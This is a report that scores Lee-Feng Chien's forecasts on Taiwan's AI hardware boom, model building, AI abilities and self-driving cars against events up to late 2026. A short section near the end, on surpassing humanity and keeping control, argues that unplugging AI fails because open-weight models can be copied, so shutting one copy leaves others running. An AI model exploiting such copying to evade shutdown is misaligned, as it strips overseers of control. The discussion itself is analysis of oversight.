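# Lee-Feng Chien's AI forecasts and how they have held up

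## Lee-Feng Chien and how to check his forecasts

Lee-Feng Chien (簡立峰) is a Taiwanese computer scientist who ran Google's Taiwan office from 2006 to 2020 and has since become one of the island's most quoted speakers on artificial intelligence. In talks and interviews since 2017, he has made predictions about Taiwan's hardware makers, the companies that build AI models, what those models would be able to do, and how jobs would change. Many of these predictions are now old enough to check against events up to December 2026. Checking them fairly takes care because Chien mostly speaks to general audiences, seldom gives probabilities, and often doesn't say when he expects something to happen.

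### Career and interests

Chien received his doctorate in 1991 for research on Chinese language models, programs that predict the next word of a text. Two years later he and Lin-Shan Lee built the world's first Chinese speech recognition system, according to the speaker's biography in Academia Sinica's *Dancing with AI* (2024). Chien worked at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, until Google hired him.

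The same biography gives 2005 as the year he started at Google, which is almost certainly a year too early. In *Supporting the growth of an Intelligent Taiwan*, a 2018 post on Google's blog, Chien writes that the company's first Taiwan office dates to 2006 and that he was its only employee at the time. The biography in Taiwan AI Academy's *AI Policy, Taiwan's Choices* (2025) repeats Academia Sinica's text nearly word for word but gives the year as 2006.

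Appier, a Taiwanese company that sells AI marketing software, announced Chien as an independent board member in February 2020, shortly after he retired from Google (Appier, 2020). Mash's *Google Taiwan's "No. 1 Employee," Jian Lifeng, joins the board of directors* reports that he also joined the board of iKala, another Taiwanese AI company. He co-founded an angel fund, which invests in very young companies, and mentors start-ups. By January 2026, he was an independent director of Appier, the travel-booking firm KKday, the chip designer Airoha, the food group Uni-President and the computer maker ASUS, according to NPUST's *企業 AI 賦能與未來人才* (2026), a speaker's page from a university in southern Taiwan. He also sat on the board of Chunghwa Telecom for the government and advised the cabinet's economic development committee.

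When Chien says that AI will spread or that Taiwan will profit from it, he is often talking about his own companies' prospects. Whether he had a stake in a company when he mentioned it depends on the date. In January 2018, as Google's manager, he posted the slide deck *Opportunities & Challenges in Building AI Startups*, which advertises Google's AI chip and its software library TensorFlow. The deck ends with a slide on Appier, whose board he joined two years later. In a radio interview in autumn 2023 he named Appier, iKala and KKday as start-ups he had helped to expand abroad, and Taiwan AI Academy's *生成式 AI 開啟的技術與產業革新* (2023) confirms that he was then a director of the first two. NPUST's list includes his ASUS seat but gives no starting dates, so it cannot show that he had a stake in ASUS when he mentioned its "AI PC" on the radio.

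None of this makes a forecast wrong, but it affects how much we can learn from a forecast about his judgement, because an AI company's director has reasons to predict growth whatever he privately thinks. Predictions that don't serve his employer's interests deserve more attention. He made one with no obvious benefit to Google while he still worked there, when he told an audience at Tamkang University that the internet had done Taiwan more harm than good over the previous decade and that AI would make this worse.

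### His words and other people's

The best single source is the radio interview. Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI迎來真正「電腦」時代* (2023) contains a full transcript, including his hesitations. At one point the transcript mistakenly has "twenty people" around the world using the most popular models, where Chien surely meant a vastly larger number. The slides and the signed blog post are also his own words, but the slides are terse and the blog post is a company announcement.

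Press articles need more caution, even where they quote Chien directly. The same centre wrote up the interview as an article, *AI讓我們八十分才算及格*, which has Chien saying in a single quotation that early computers did arithmetic and gave back whatever people put in. In the transcript, a digression on the Chinese word for "computer" and a question from the host separate the two points, though joining them doesn't change his meaning. In a later article, *1%使用者擁99%資源*, the forecast that high tariffs would leave Taiwanese firms no option but to build factories in America is in the journalist's words. Only Chien's reaction to that prospect ("why not?") is in quotation marks.

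The campus newspaper published Chien's Tamkang speech, *人工智慧的發展* (2018), in the first person under his name, but a reporter wrote it up, so it is not direct testimony. The text includes a claim that Google worked with Acer to make its first USB stick, which is probably a garbled reference to the Chromebook, a laptop that Acer did make for Google.

The roughest source is *2017人工智慧年會筆記*, a set of notes that an audience member typed during a talk on 9 November 2017 and later posted. The notes are fragmentary and contain errors such as "AI on Carl" for "AI on Car", but they are useful for their date.

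### Terms

Chien explains language models with a word game. When a speaker begins a sentence with "today the weather is very", a listener thinks of "good" or "bad". If the speaker has already mentioned a gale and heavy rain, only "bad" is left. A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word in this way, and it can then answer questions and write. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, is the best-known example. Generative AI is the broader class of AI that produces text, images, code or other content. An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a multi-step task for its user.

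Several of his forecasts concern hardware. A GPU is a chip, originally for graphics, that developers use to train and run most AI models. An AI server is a data-centre computer built around GPUs or similar chips. Edge AI runs on a device such as a phone, laptop, car or drone instead of in a data centre. An open-weight model is one whose parameters (the numbers set in training) anyone can download and run.

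### From a remark to a verdict

Checking a forecast starts with finding its earliest dated wording, because people who return to a theme for years tend to sharpen it as events come in, and the later version then gets mistaken for foresight. Words also change meaning. In the Tamkang speech, Chien described the smartphone as turning into an "agent", meaning that a phone holds so much about its owner that it represents the owner better than the owner does. In 2026 that sounds like an early prediction of AI agents, but he was not talking about software that plans tasks.

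The next question is whether the remark is a forecast at all. When Chien (2021) wrote in *Trends of AI* that machine learning models had become larger and more expensive to train, he was describing the present. When he tells start-ups to add Japan to their home market, he is giving advice. Google's 2018 hiring and training plan for Taiwan, which he announced, was a promise that the company had the power to keep. Hopes are the hardest to tell apart from forecasts. Asked on the radio whether Taiwan really had a chance in software, Chien answered that he believed it but could not say he thought so, and added that he did not yet know. A generous reader who counts this as a prediction only if Taiwanese software does well can never find him wrong.

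Checking a forecast also means establishing whose it is. A borrowed forecast is a figure that Chien repeated from a bank, consultancy or market researcher. The usual sign is a round number attached to a distant year, with no reasoning. In the radio interview, he gave a figure for the share of marketing text that machines would write by 2030, called it a conservative estimate, and then said he hoped for less. The credit or blame for a borrowed forecast belongs mainly to whoever produced it, though Chien is responsible for deciding to repeat it. Misjudging whose forecast it is can give him credit for a bank's research or spare him blame for a number he had plainly adopted as his own.

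Checking a forecast also requires a deadline and a measure, both taken from his wording. The 2017 notes list self-driving as a possible new application "in the next two or three years", which sets a deadline of November 2020. It is unclear what would count, since a test car and a taxi service are both applications. A checker who already knows what happened may be tempted to choose the measure that fits, or to stretch "two or three years" to eight.

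It makes sense to look up the outcome only after that, ideally from someone who counted it rather than projected it. A common mistake is to stop at the first convenient number. Research firms define markets differently and revise their counts, so one source is rarely enough.

The last step is the verdict, one of five:

- Borne out: it happened by the deadline, on the measure already fixed.
- Partly borne out: one part came true and another did not, or the direction was right and the size or timing was well off.
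- Not borne out: the deadline passed and it had not happened.
- Not yet due: the deadline falls after December 2026.
- Too vague to score: no outcome would clearly have counted against it.

Even a large set of verdicts can mislead if it covers only Chien's memorable remarks. The broadcaster's programme notes for the 2023 interview feature his line that the whole world is mining while Taiwan sells the shovels, but omit his marketing figure, which is less memorable and much easier to score.

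### A worked example: smart speakers

One of the slides from January 2018, headed "Trends: AI at Home", covers smart speakers, which are loudspeakers with a built-in voice assistant, such as Amazon's Echo. Chien put sales at 24 million units in 2017 and gave an "estimated" 100 million units and 13 billion US dollars for 2020. He named no source. The notes from November 2017 have the same heading but no numbers, so January 2018 is the earliest date that can be confirmed for the figures.

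The 2017 number was probably a forecast, although it is presented like a plain fact. In October 2017 the trade site Voicebot reported, in *Smart Speakers Sales Grow 300% in 2017, 24 Million Globally* (2017), that the research firm Strategy Analytics expected 24 million shipments for the year, half of them in the final quarter. The actual count came out in late February 2018, after Chien had posted his slides. Strategy Analytics' *Explosive growth for smart speakers continues* (2018) put it at 32 million, with more than 18 million in the last quarter.

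*Smart Speaker Market to hit $13bn by 2024* (2017), from the market research firm Global Market Insights, is the most likely source of the slide's 2020 figures. It predicted revenue above 13 billion dollars and shipments of over 100 million units. Both numbers match the slide, but the firm gave them for 2024. The link is therefore an inference, and another firm may have published the same figures for 2020.

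Four estimates of smart speaker sales in 2020 are all at least a third above the slide's 100 million. Strategy Analytics' *Global Smart Speaker Sales Cross 150 Million Units for 2020* puts sales above 150 million, including speakers with screens. Blake Kozak of the research firm Omdia reported 154 million, and Paxton (2021), in *Alexa, tell me about the smart speaker market in 2021*, gave 166.2 million. Canalys' *Global smart speaker market set to reach 163 million units in 2021* describes that total as 21% growth, which implies about 135 million for 2020.

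The firms disagree far more about 2019. Strategy Analytics' *New record for Smart Speakers as global sales reached 146.9 million* (2020) puts that year's sales well above 100 million, while Omdia's growth rate of 58% for 2020 implies only about 97 million. The claim "sales will first pass 100 million in 2020" would therefore be correct by Omdia's figures but wrong by Strategy Analytics'.

The slide's revenue figure was closer. Kozak gave 2020 sales revenue as 11.3 billion dollars, so 13 billion was about 15% too high. (The same note also lists a "total smart speaker revenue" of 3.2 billion, with no explanation of the difference.) Much of that closeness was luck, because the slide had too few speakers at too high a price and the two errors largely cancelled. Its 13 billion dollars for 100 million units works out to 130 dollars a speaker, compared with about 73 from Omdia's figures.

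The unit estimate, on the other hand, was better than it looks. The slide had units growing from 24 million to 100 million in three years, or about 61% a year. By Strategy Analytics' own counts, the market grew from 32 million to 150 million, or roughly 67% a year. If the slide had started from the true 2017 figure of 32 million, the same growth rate would have given about 133 million, so most of the shortfall came from the starting number.

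If the slide is read as Chien's own forecast for 2020, it was partly correct. It was right about very fast growth and close on revenue, but a third too low on units by most counts. Global Market Insights' version, "over 100 million by 2024", was correct, since shipments were 148 million in 2024 according to TechInsights' *Q4 2024 Smart Speaker Results*. It was also a much easier target, which the market had passed by 2020 at the latest.

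Changing the year from 2024 to 2020 made the forecast more informative. If Chien changed it on purpose, because he expected the market to move faster than the researchers did, he deserves some credit. If he miscopied the year, he was lucky. If he took the figures from another firm's forecast for 2020, that firm should be judged on the result. The slide cites no source, so the forecast is best recorded as "partly borne out, borrowed", and we can infer little from it about his own foresight.

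The text below the numbers on the slide is probably Chien's own. In it, he described speakers as the first smart services in the home and a way to collect natural conversation, and warned that Taiwan would struggle with local language and a small market. He gave no date or measure for these claims, so they are too vague to score.

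## Taiwan's hardware boom and the race to build AI models

Chien made his gloomiest forecast, also one of his earliest, in his Tamkang University speech on 21 October 2017, which the campus newspaper printed on 20 November. The October date fits his description of AlphaGo Zero as brand new, because Google's DeepMind had published the program that same week. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from only the rules.

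Chien claimed that the internet had hurt Taiwan and that AI would make this worse. He also suggested that the world might end up with only two countries, "China" and "non-China". His reasoning in the printed speech is about platforms, meaning services that everybody has to use. He argued that online shopping platforms sell below cost to learn who wants what, and then monopolise the supply chain. On that logic, a country with no big platforms of its own becomes a customer of other countries' platforms.

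He was much more optimistic about hardware. He told the audience that contract manufacturers could take orders from whichever industry was growing. He also praised Taiwan for having three of the world's hundred biggest research spenders: the chipmaker TSMC, the chip designer MediaTek and the assembler Foxconn. According to a news report in the same paper, he named semiconductors and 5G as good opportunities. His later enthusiasm for Taiwanese hardware was therefore consistent with his views in 2017. His mistake that year was to expect the lack of platforms to cost Taiwan more than the hardware would earn.

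Taiwan's economy grew 8.76% in 2025, according to 卡優新聞網's *全年經濟成長衝11.05％ 上揚力道創39年來最強* (2026). In late November 2026 the government's statistics agency raised its forecast for 2026 to 13.28%, the highest in 48 years, as 黃 reported in *創48年新高！主計總處估今年經濟成長率「破13%」、明年人均GDP破5萬美元* (2026). The agency attributes most of this growth to AI. The median household's disposable income rose only 3.4% in 2025, less than the economy grew, but the gap between rich and poor narrowed slightly. It is very hard to argue from this that AI has done Taiwan more harm than good, so the forecast that it would was not borne out.

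The "two countries" remark is too vague to score. Chien gave no date, and it's unclear whether he meant governments, markets or technology.

### Selling shovels

On 28 December 2022, a month after ChatGPT came out, Chien told the trade newspaper DIGITIMES that because AI models need a lot of computing power, Taiwan's server and hardware makers "will continue to reap the benefits". Lin and Wu, in *Lee-Feng Chien, former Google Taiwan director*, record no number or deadline for this prediction. Chien made the same point in the autumn 2023 radio interview with his line about selling shovels.

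The best single source for testing this is a 2025 review by Taiwan's central bank (中央銀行), *近期 AI 發展趨勢對台灣經濟成長影響與 Dot-com泡沫成因之比較*. The table below uses its figures.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Taiwan's industrial production | −1.65% | −12.3% | +11.77% | +16.48% (Jan–Sep) |
| Electronics and communications products, share of exports | 55.2% | 60.6% | 65.2% | 73.7% (Jan–Nov) |
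| Investment by eight large cloud companies, US$ billion | 168 | 163 | 261 | 431 (forecast) |

In December 2023, there was good reason to doubt the prediction Chien had made the year before. Taiwan's industrial production fell by 12.3% in 2023, and the electronics industry accounted for more than half of the drop. The cloud companies, which buy most AI servers, spent slightly less than in 2022.

By the end of 2025, Taiwanese companies were assembling about 90% of the world's AI servers, according to the central bank. Taiwan's goods exports in the third quarter of 2026 were 44.63% higher than a year earlier. 卡優新聞網's *經濟成長率大幅上調 今年破13％明年6.51％* (2026) reports that the statistics agency expected exports of 277.1 billion US dollars in the fourth quarter alone. The agency's forecast for 2027 implies exports of about 939 billion US dollars for the whole of 2026, roughly 47% more than in 2025. Shortages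 of memory chips and circuit-board materials have pushed up prices, which accounts for some of the growth.

The prediction was correct. It was easy in that Chien only had to get the direction right, but professional forecasters who had to give a number did badly. In the first half of 2025, most of the institutions that the central bank follows expected Taiwan's economy to grow by less than 3% that year, and it grew almost three times as fast.

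Chien's other two hardware claims from the radio interview have held up less well. He told the host that AI chips could "certainly only" come from TSMC in Taiwan, according to Taiwan FactCheck Center's transcript. He was mostly describing 2023, but the claim is easy to test as a forecast. It was partly borne out, since Taiwanese foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs) still produced most AI chips at the end of 2025. However, the Chinese foundry SMIC makes AI chips for Huawei, and TSMC has also made them outside Taiwan. Nvidia announced in October 2025 that TSMC's plant in Arizona had produced its first wafer of Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's most advanced.

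Chien's forecast about the AI PC is harder to judge. He argued that Taiwan, once a great PC power, had missed out on phones but would now recover its position because much computing would have to move onto new kinds of PC. He pointed out that ASUS, whose board he now sits on, was already using the name "AI PC".

The name "AI PC" did catch on. In August 2025 the research firm Gartner expected about 78 million AI PCs to ship that year, or 31% of all PCs. But an AI PC is usually just a new PC whose processor has a section for running AI models, so people who needed a new computer would get one anyway. The sales figures therefore aren't evidence that Taiwan regained anything. Lenovo, HP and Dell, none of them Taiwanese, led the PC market in 2023 and still led it in 2025. Taiwanese factories had never stopped building most of the world's laptops, so Taiwan had little manufacturing share to regain.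 Chien didn't say whether he meant brands, factories or profits, and he gave no date, so the forecast is too vague to score. On the most natural reading, market share for Taiwanese brands, it was not going well.

### One industry and one company

In March 2024, Chien warned a forum in Taipei that relying on a single industry "or even one single company" was a top risk factor, the Taipei Times reported. He said TSMC was worth almost as much as Taiwan produced in a year. Seven years earlier, he had called Taiwan's hardware sector ideal because it was not concentrated in one group.

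TSMC's market value in Taipei has since grown, passing one trillion US dollars in July 2025, and by January 2026 Chien was showing a slide that ranked TSMC above Taiwan's GDP. The economy has grown quickly too. 三立新聞網's *主計總處上修全年經濟成長13.28% 創近半世紀高點* (2026) reports the statistics agency's estimate of 46,767 dollars of GDP per head for 2026, which implies a total of about 1.09 trillion dollars for a population of 23.3 million.

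Comparing TSMC's market value with Taiwan's GDP is a poor way to measure how much Taiwan depends on the company. Market value is what investors would pay for all of a company's future profits, while GDP is one year's output. TSMC's value could double because investors became more optimistic, even if no more Taiwanese workers depended on it.

Exports are a better guide. The central bank calculates a concentration index by squaring each product group's percentage share of exports, adding up the squares and taking the square root, so a country that exported only one product group would score 100. Taiwan's score rose from 47.5 in 2017 to a record 57.1 in the first eleven months of 2025, which supports the "single industry" half of Chien's warning.

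The index can't distinguish TSMC from other electronics firms, and concentration at the company level is less stark. Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron assemble servers, and by July 2026 three Taiwanese companies besides TSMC were among the 150 most valuable in the world. But they still have many of the same customers. In August 2026 the statistics agency listed four main uncertainties, starting with whether American cloud companies would keep up their spending. If those companies cut back sharply, having four giant companies instead of one wouldn't help Taiwan much.

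The warning is too vague to score as a forecast, because a risk can be real for decades without anything going wrong. But it was sound analysis, and Chien gave it while the boom was making almost everybody in the audience richer.

### Moving to the United States

In spring 2025, American tariffs raised a different worry, that Taiwan's factories would leave. Chien thought a complete move was unlikely. Most suppliers for the B200, Nvidia's main server product at the time, were in Taiwan, and so were several hundred thousand skilled workers. Many suppliers also had profit margins too thin to cover American costs. Chien told Taiwan FactCheck Center that he hadn't seen many companies that could move so fast.

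Taiwan's direct exports to the United States rose by 73.4% in the first eleven months of 2025, which suggests that production was not leaving quickly, since a rapid shift to American factories would probably have slowed those exports. The United States also overtook China as a destination for Taiwanese goods, with 30.4% of exports against 26.8%. Companies have kept building in Taiwan too. Private investment there was 24.44% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, after inflation, and imports of chipmaking equipment were up 36.04%.

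Some work has moved. TSMC's Arizona wafer is the most important example, but the process has been slow. TSMC had announced the plant more than five years earlier, in May 2020, and at the time of Nvidia's announcement the chips still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory. Work has also shifted, with less notice, to Mexico, where several Taiwanese companies assemble servers for American customers. Taiwan's exports to Mexico almost tripled in 2025 but were still only 3.6% of its total exports.

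Chien's forecast proved correct. His reasons were also better than the usual argument that nobody else has TSMC's technology, because they covered the hundreds of ordinary suppliers which that argument leaves out. But the word "completely" made his forecast easier to satisfy, since it would still hold if Taiwanese companies moved a third of their production to America.

### From assembler to integrator

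Chien's most recent hardware claim is about those thin margins. At a forum on 21 July 2026, he argued that some Taiwanese companies had moved from pure manufacturing into system integration, designing and delivering whole systems instead of building parts to order. He expected this to raise gross margins (the share of revenue left after direct production costs) and create more work for other suppliers, according to TechNews 科技新報's *不只台積電，這三家台灣公司市值也進入全球 150 大！簡立峰點出毛利拉升、供應鏈擴張關鍵* (2026).

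The early evidence is mixed. One would expect Delta Electronics, which supplies power and cooling equipment for data centres, to benefit. In the third quarter of 2026 it had record revenue but a lower gross margin, and its profit fell from the previous quarter, as 郭 reported in *台達電毛利率為何下滑？* (2026). The company said the bottlenecks in building data centres were shortages of materials, electricity and skilled workers. These shortages could easily be temporary.

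A more lasting problem might be who designs the systems. 數位時代's *做了全世界AI硬體，台灣為何沒有定規格的話語權？* (2026) points out that Taiwan builds the world's AI hardware while others set the specifications. An integrator that has to follow its customer's design has less room to charge for its own. Chien gave a clear measure, gross margin, but no date, and a few months is too short a time to judge his forecast.

### The race to build models

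Chien was far more confident about hardware than about AI models. In the 2023 radio interview, he estimated that each attempt to train a large language model took about 10,000 GPUs and 10 million US dollars, with no guarantee that the result would be good. He argued that only a few American companies had the money, people and data to do this, and that China would struggle to keep up.

Chien argued that Chinese developers would run short of data. His reasoning was roughly that a model needs a huge amount of text, and search engine companies are best placed to collect it. In his account, American search engines cover the whole world's web, while China's Baidu covers only Chinese pages, and over 70% of online text is in English while only about 2% is in Chinese.

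The argument is weakest where it generalizes from Baidu to China. A company doesn't need its own search engine to collect English text, because it can crawl the web or download large collections for free. By 2023, OpenAI had already built ChatGPT without owning a search engine.

Chien himself had also raised the best objection. In March 2023 he told an industry forum that different languages posed no great obstacle because they could be treated as systems of tokens, the small pieces into which a model splits text, Lin and Lu report in *Former Google director sees long-term needs for Taiwan to cultivate large language models*. He made much the same point in the radio interview to explain why ChatGPT could answer in Chinese. If an American model can learn from English text and answer in Chinese, a Chinese model can too.

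Events supported the argument about fifteen months later, in January 2025, when the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that it described as at least as good as the leading American ones at a fraction of the cost. Nvidia lost 589 billion dollars of market value in a day, as Project Syndicate's *Why Does DeepSeek Matter?* (2025) recounts.

HKU Business School's *DeepSeek vs. OpenAI* (2025) puts R1's training cost at 5.57 million dollars, about 5% of the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4. The figure understates DeepSeek's spending because it covers only the final training run of R1's base model, not the earlier experiments. But it is about half of what Chien had said a single attempt would cost. OpenAI's next model, o3-mini, scored 87.3% on a mathematics test to R1's 79.8%, but cost eight times as much per use.

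Chien's forecast that a shortage of Chinese text would hold China back was wrong, since R1 came closer to the leading models than the forecast implied. His wider claim that only a few American companies could train the largest models was partly right, because the best public models still come from American companies. Where China lags, a shortage of chips is a likelier reason than a shortage of text. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, which Chien didn't mention in the interview.

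By January 2026 he had changed his mind. On a slide from that month, he described AI as concentrated in a few American and Chinese companies, under the label "G2". This was a fair description at the time, but it came a year after DeepSeek's release, so it doesn't count as foresight. His 2017 line about China and non-China was more accurate than what he told the radio audience six years later.

### Taiwan's own models

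Taiwan looked even more likely than China, with its 1.4 billion people, to run short of text, because it uses Traditional characters and accounts for only a small part of that 2%. At the March 2023 forum, Chien thought Taiwan would struggle to compete with the big international companies in the short term. He still wanted it to develop models and train language specialists, who were scarce, in case needs emerged that foreign companies couldn't meet.

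The short-term forecast was borne out. No Taiwanese model has come close to the leading American or Chinese ones.

By autumn he had decided that the special needs were law and education. He argued on the radio that a country has to handle these itself. A Taiwanese driver who asks ChatGPT about the law after an accident, he said, might get an answer based on American rules. In education, he worried that language models for English-speaking children would arrive quickly and leave Taiwanese pupils behind. He didn't want to find in "3 or 5 years" that Taiwan still had no language model for its own schools, and joked that there would then be no point in trying any more, because learning English would be faster.

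Chien said Taiwan probably couldn't build a foundation model, the general-purpose model produced by the first and most expensive stage of training. But it could adapt somebody else's, either by training it further on local material or by giving it carefully written instructions.

Chien's forecast was almost exactly right about the method. The best-known result is TAIDE, the "Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine", which Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council began in 2023. In April 2024 the council released a version with 7 billion parameters, made by further training Meta's open-weight Llama 2 on Traditional Chinese text. Later versions start from newer Llama models and from Google's Gemma. Foxconn took the same approach with FoxBrain, which it announced in March 2025 and built on Llama 3.1. MediaTek's research arm did too with its Breeze models.

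Adapting a foreign model is cheap and sensible, but it makes Taiwan depend on Meta or Google continuing to give their models away. The local version also keeps much of what the original learned from mostly English text, which is the problem Chien wanted to solve.

These are mainly general-purpose models, whereas Chien had asked for specialised ones. National Chung Hsing University has built an agricultural question-answering service on TAIDE, so the approach can work for a single field. But in January 2026, Chien listed among Taiwan's challenges large gaps in how well models handle Traditional Chinese for law, government and education, the fields he cared about most.

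Money may not be the main obstacle. Taiwan's government has planned more than 100 billion Taiwan dollars (about 3 billion US dollars) for AI projects, but the central bank's summary of the plan lists the key technologies as silicon photonics, quantum computers, robots and unmanned vehicles. These suit a country that is good at hardware, though they will do little for pupils who need a tutor in Traditional Chinese.

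Chien's "3 or 5 years" was more a hope than a prediction. Counted from the interview, the three-year deadline passed in October 2026 and the five-year deadline is October 2028, so it is too early to judge the statement even as a prediction.

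## What AI would be able to do and which uses would spread

In the autumn 2023 radio interview, the host asked Chien what people could still do better than AI. He answered that ChatGPT currently couldn't reason or plan. It sometimes got mathematics right, but he didn't think it had any real mathematical ability. According to Taiwan FactCheck Center's transcript, he guessed that language models might cover about a tenth of what people can do. He said other methods might achieve the rest within a few years, or never. He personally assumed that AI wouldn't do so in his lifetime, which he hoped would be long.

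Chien's remark about reasoning, planning and mathematics describes ChatGPT in 2023, so progress in later models doesn't make it wrong. The lifetime remark is a forecast, and the nine tenths presumably include those abilities, since he had just named them as things people have and ChatGPT lacks. If AI has since acquired them, part of the forecast has already failed.

### Reasoning, planning and mathematics

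By Chien's own account, it took about two years. In his January 2026 slides, which NPUST posted, he listed mathematics among AI's abilities for 2024 and added reasoning, planning and agents for 2025. He also noted AI's silver in 2024 and gold in 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils.

He credited the silver to Gemini, Google's large language model, but it was mainly the work of AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, specialised Google DeepMind systems that search for formal proofs. These are arguably the "other methods" he had allowed for in 2023. A year later, though, Gemini showed that a language model could also succeed, reaching gold by reasoning in ordinary language.

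In autumn 2026 AI went beyond olympiad problems, which have known answers. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, followed in November. These proofs refute the argument, still possible in 2025, that the models had only learned exam technique, and they seem to meet any reasonable definition of real mathematical ability.

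To illustrate planning, Chien's slides include a test from the company Andon Labs in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business over a long period, handling ordering, stock, prices and customer complaints. He put Gemini 3's result at 5,000 dollars. The business is small, but a model that couldn't plan would soon run out of stock or money.

Chien's forecast that AI would not be able to reason, plan or do mathematics in his lifetime has therefore not held up. Even as a description of 2023, "no reasoning" was probably too strong because, as he had explained earlier in the interview, ChatGPT became far more capable when users taught it a method step by step. He compared this to giving it a fishing rod instead of a fish. OpenAI trained its first reasoning models, released in September 2024, to work through problems step by step without being asked.

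### The other nine tenths

The lifetime forecast as a whole is not yet due. When it is, it will be hard to judge because nobody has a list of human abilities from which to calculate a proportion.

Chien's later remarks suggest that he has moved a long way from his estimate of "a tenth". By January 2026 he had narrowed his list of AI's weak points to its links with the real world, the unwritten knowledge inside companies, knowledge of physical things, dexterity and empathy. In an October 2026 column for the magazine 數位時代, he wrote that AI still lacked many abilities needed to solve problems, and told people to work on skills such as asking questions, critical thinking and leadership. The topic of his talk on 19 November, three years after the estimate, was what remains for founders to do when AI can do most things, according to 數位時代's *EP 323. AI時代矽谷流行一人創業，但台灣適合團隊打拚，為什麼？* (2026).

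Someone who keeps revising their list of what AI can't do yet will usually be right about the present, but the list doesn't help predict what AI will be able to do next year.

He has also repeated a forecast from technology leaders that is very hard to reconcile with the assumption that nine tenths of human ability will stay out of AI's reach for decades. The January slides quote Eric Schmidt, Google's former chairman, as expecting an AI Einstein or Newton within five years. In June, Chien told staff at a medical university, again citing technology leaders, that every child would be able to call up a tutor of that calibre within four years. Both versions give a date of around 2030.

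At the same university, on 25 June, he said that AI without bodily senses could "absolutely" not deal with people or understand the physical world in the foreseeable future. The source is the host's press release, 中央社's *Google台灣區前總經理簡立峰受邀中醫大演講「AI賦能與未來人才」* (2026), so the word "absolutely" may not be his. The day before, he had told a trade show in Taipei that Doraemon, the helpful robot cat of Japanese comics, was "already on the way" and would help with Taiwan's shortage of workers, as 傅 (2026) reports in *簡立峰：哆啦A夢在路上，快來了！*. A useful household robot needs the physical understanding that he ruled out on the 25th. The two statements are compatible only if "AI without bodily senses" excludes robots, which have cameras and touch sensors. In that case the 25 June forecast is true almost by definition and too vague to score.

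His oldest rule for predicting what AI would be able to do was also his best. In November 2017, according to *2017人工智慧年會筆記*, he said that abilities people are born with are hard to turn into AI, while abilities they learn later are easier. Roboticists know a similar idea as Moravec's paradox. The rule implies that AI would master mathematics before dexterity, and it did. Conversation is an exception, since small children pick it up without lessons and machines also mastered it early. Still, the rule would have been a better basis for his radio answer than the list he gave.

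### Surpassing humanity, and keeping control

On 9 April 2024, an audience member in Taipei asked Chien how to stop AI getting out of control. Chien told the audience not to worry about being replaced, since AI had been "destined to surpass humanity" ever since people first designed it, according to 淡江時報's *Dr. Lee-Feng Chien*.

The 2024 remark doesn't strictly contradict the lifetime forecast, because he gave no date and "destined" could mean the next century. But his reason for calm had changed completely, from AI falling far short of people in 2023 to AI inevitably overtaking them in 2024. The new reason is strange, since most people who worry about AI worry that it might overtake us. The campus paper's English version may have lost part of his answer. As published, the remark has no date or measure, so it is too vague to score.

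His other argument has been more consistent. On both occasions he compared AI to flying, a dangerous technology that strict rules have made safe. He told the radio audience that America's aviation regulator had once predicted a hundred crashes a year, but that only a few planes a year crashed after it tightened the rules. He may have been thinking of a 1990s Boeing projection that airliners would crash almost weekly by 2015 if traffic grew and the accident rate stayed the same. He added that people write the laws and can always unplug AI, so the one thing they mustn't give it is nuclear fusion.

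The idea of pulling the plug is the weaker part of this argument. It works for a machine in one place with one owner, but anyone can copy an open-weight model, and shutting down one copy doesn't shut down the others.

The comparison with flying is better, but it depends on conditions that AI often doesn't meet. An airliner needs approval before it carries passengers, and investigators can examine each crash to find the cause. Among uses of AI, driverless taxis have come closest to meeting these conditions.

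### Self-driving cars

The 2017 notes predicted that self-driving would become a new application by November 2020. A fair reading of "new application" is a driverless service that the public can use. Test cars would be too weak a measure because Google had already been running them for years, and the phrase doesn't imply that self-driving would be a common means of transport.

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, met the deadline with a month to spare. In December 2018 it launched a commercial service for hundreds of people who had already been testing its cars, with trained drivers supervising at first (Waymo, 2018). During 2020, between 5% and 10% of its rides had no driver, and the passengers on them had to sign confidentiality agreements. On 8 October 2020 it opened driverless rides to the public in the Phoenix area (Waymo, 2020).

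The forecast barely came true, and in only one city. Google and Waymo share a parent company, so Chien may have known more about the schedule than his audience did.

The service took much longer to grow. Chien's January 2026 slides show Waymo's paid rides in San Francisco and Los Angeles rising from 150,000 to 250,000 a week. By November 2026 the company was giving more than half a million a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). A listener at the 2017 talk who expected to commute in such a car by 2020 would almost certainly have been disappointed.

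The notes also include the idea that self-driving would help mobile games and livestreaming, by freeing up people's time, and hurt insurers. Neither effect is dated, but the one on insurers is at least plausible, because fewer crashes could reduce the need for insurance. By Waymo's own figures, its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the software and the cars keep changing, so the older miles may not describe today's cars. Remote staff also step in when a car has trouble.

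Events in November 2026 were a good test of Chien's faith in regulation. On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway near San Francisco. In a separate incident, another tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and the company paused its freeway rides in every other market. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries.

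This looks a lot like aviation, in that the regulator grounded the service within a week, without waiting for somebody to die. But similar incidents that May had already led to restrictions and corrections. Waymo brought freeway rides back from late July, and its cars then drove into construction zones again. California could stop the cars quickly but could not ensure that the repair worked. Cars are also an easy case, because each has a permit, a known operator and a known location. An agent running on a rented computer may have none of these. Chien never said what would count as AI being under control, so his general forecast is too vague to score.

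### Phones and search engines

Chien said in the Tamkang speech that the smartphone was becoming its owner's agent. The remark describes what phones had already become by 2017, has no deadline, and is too vague to score as a forecast.

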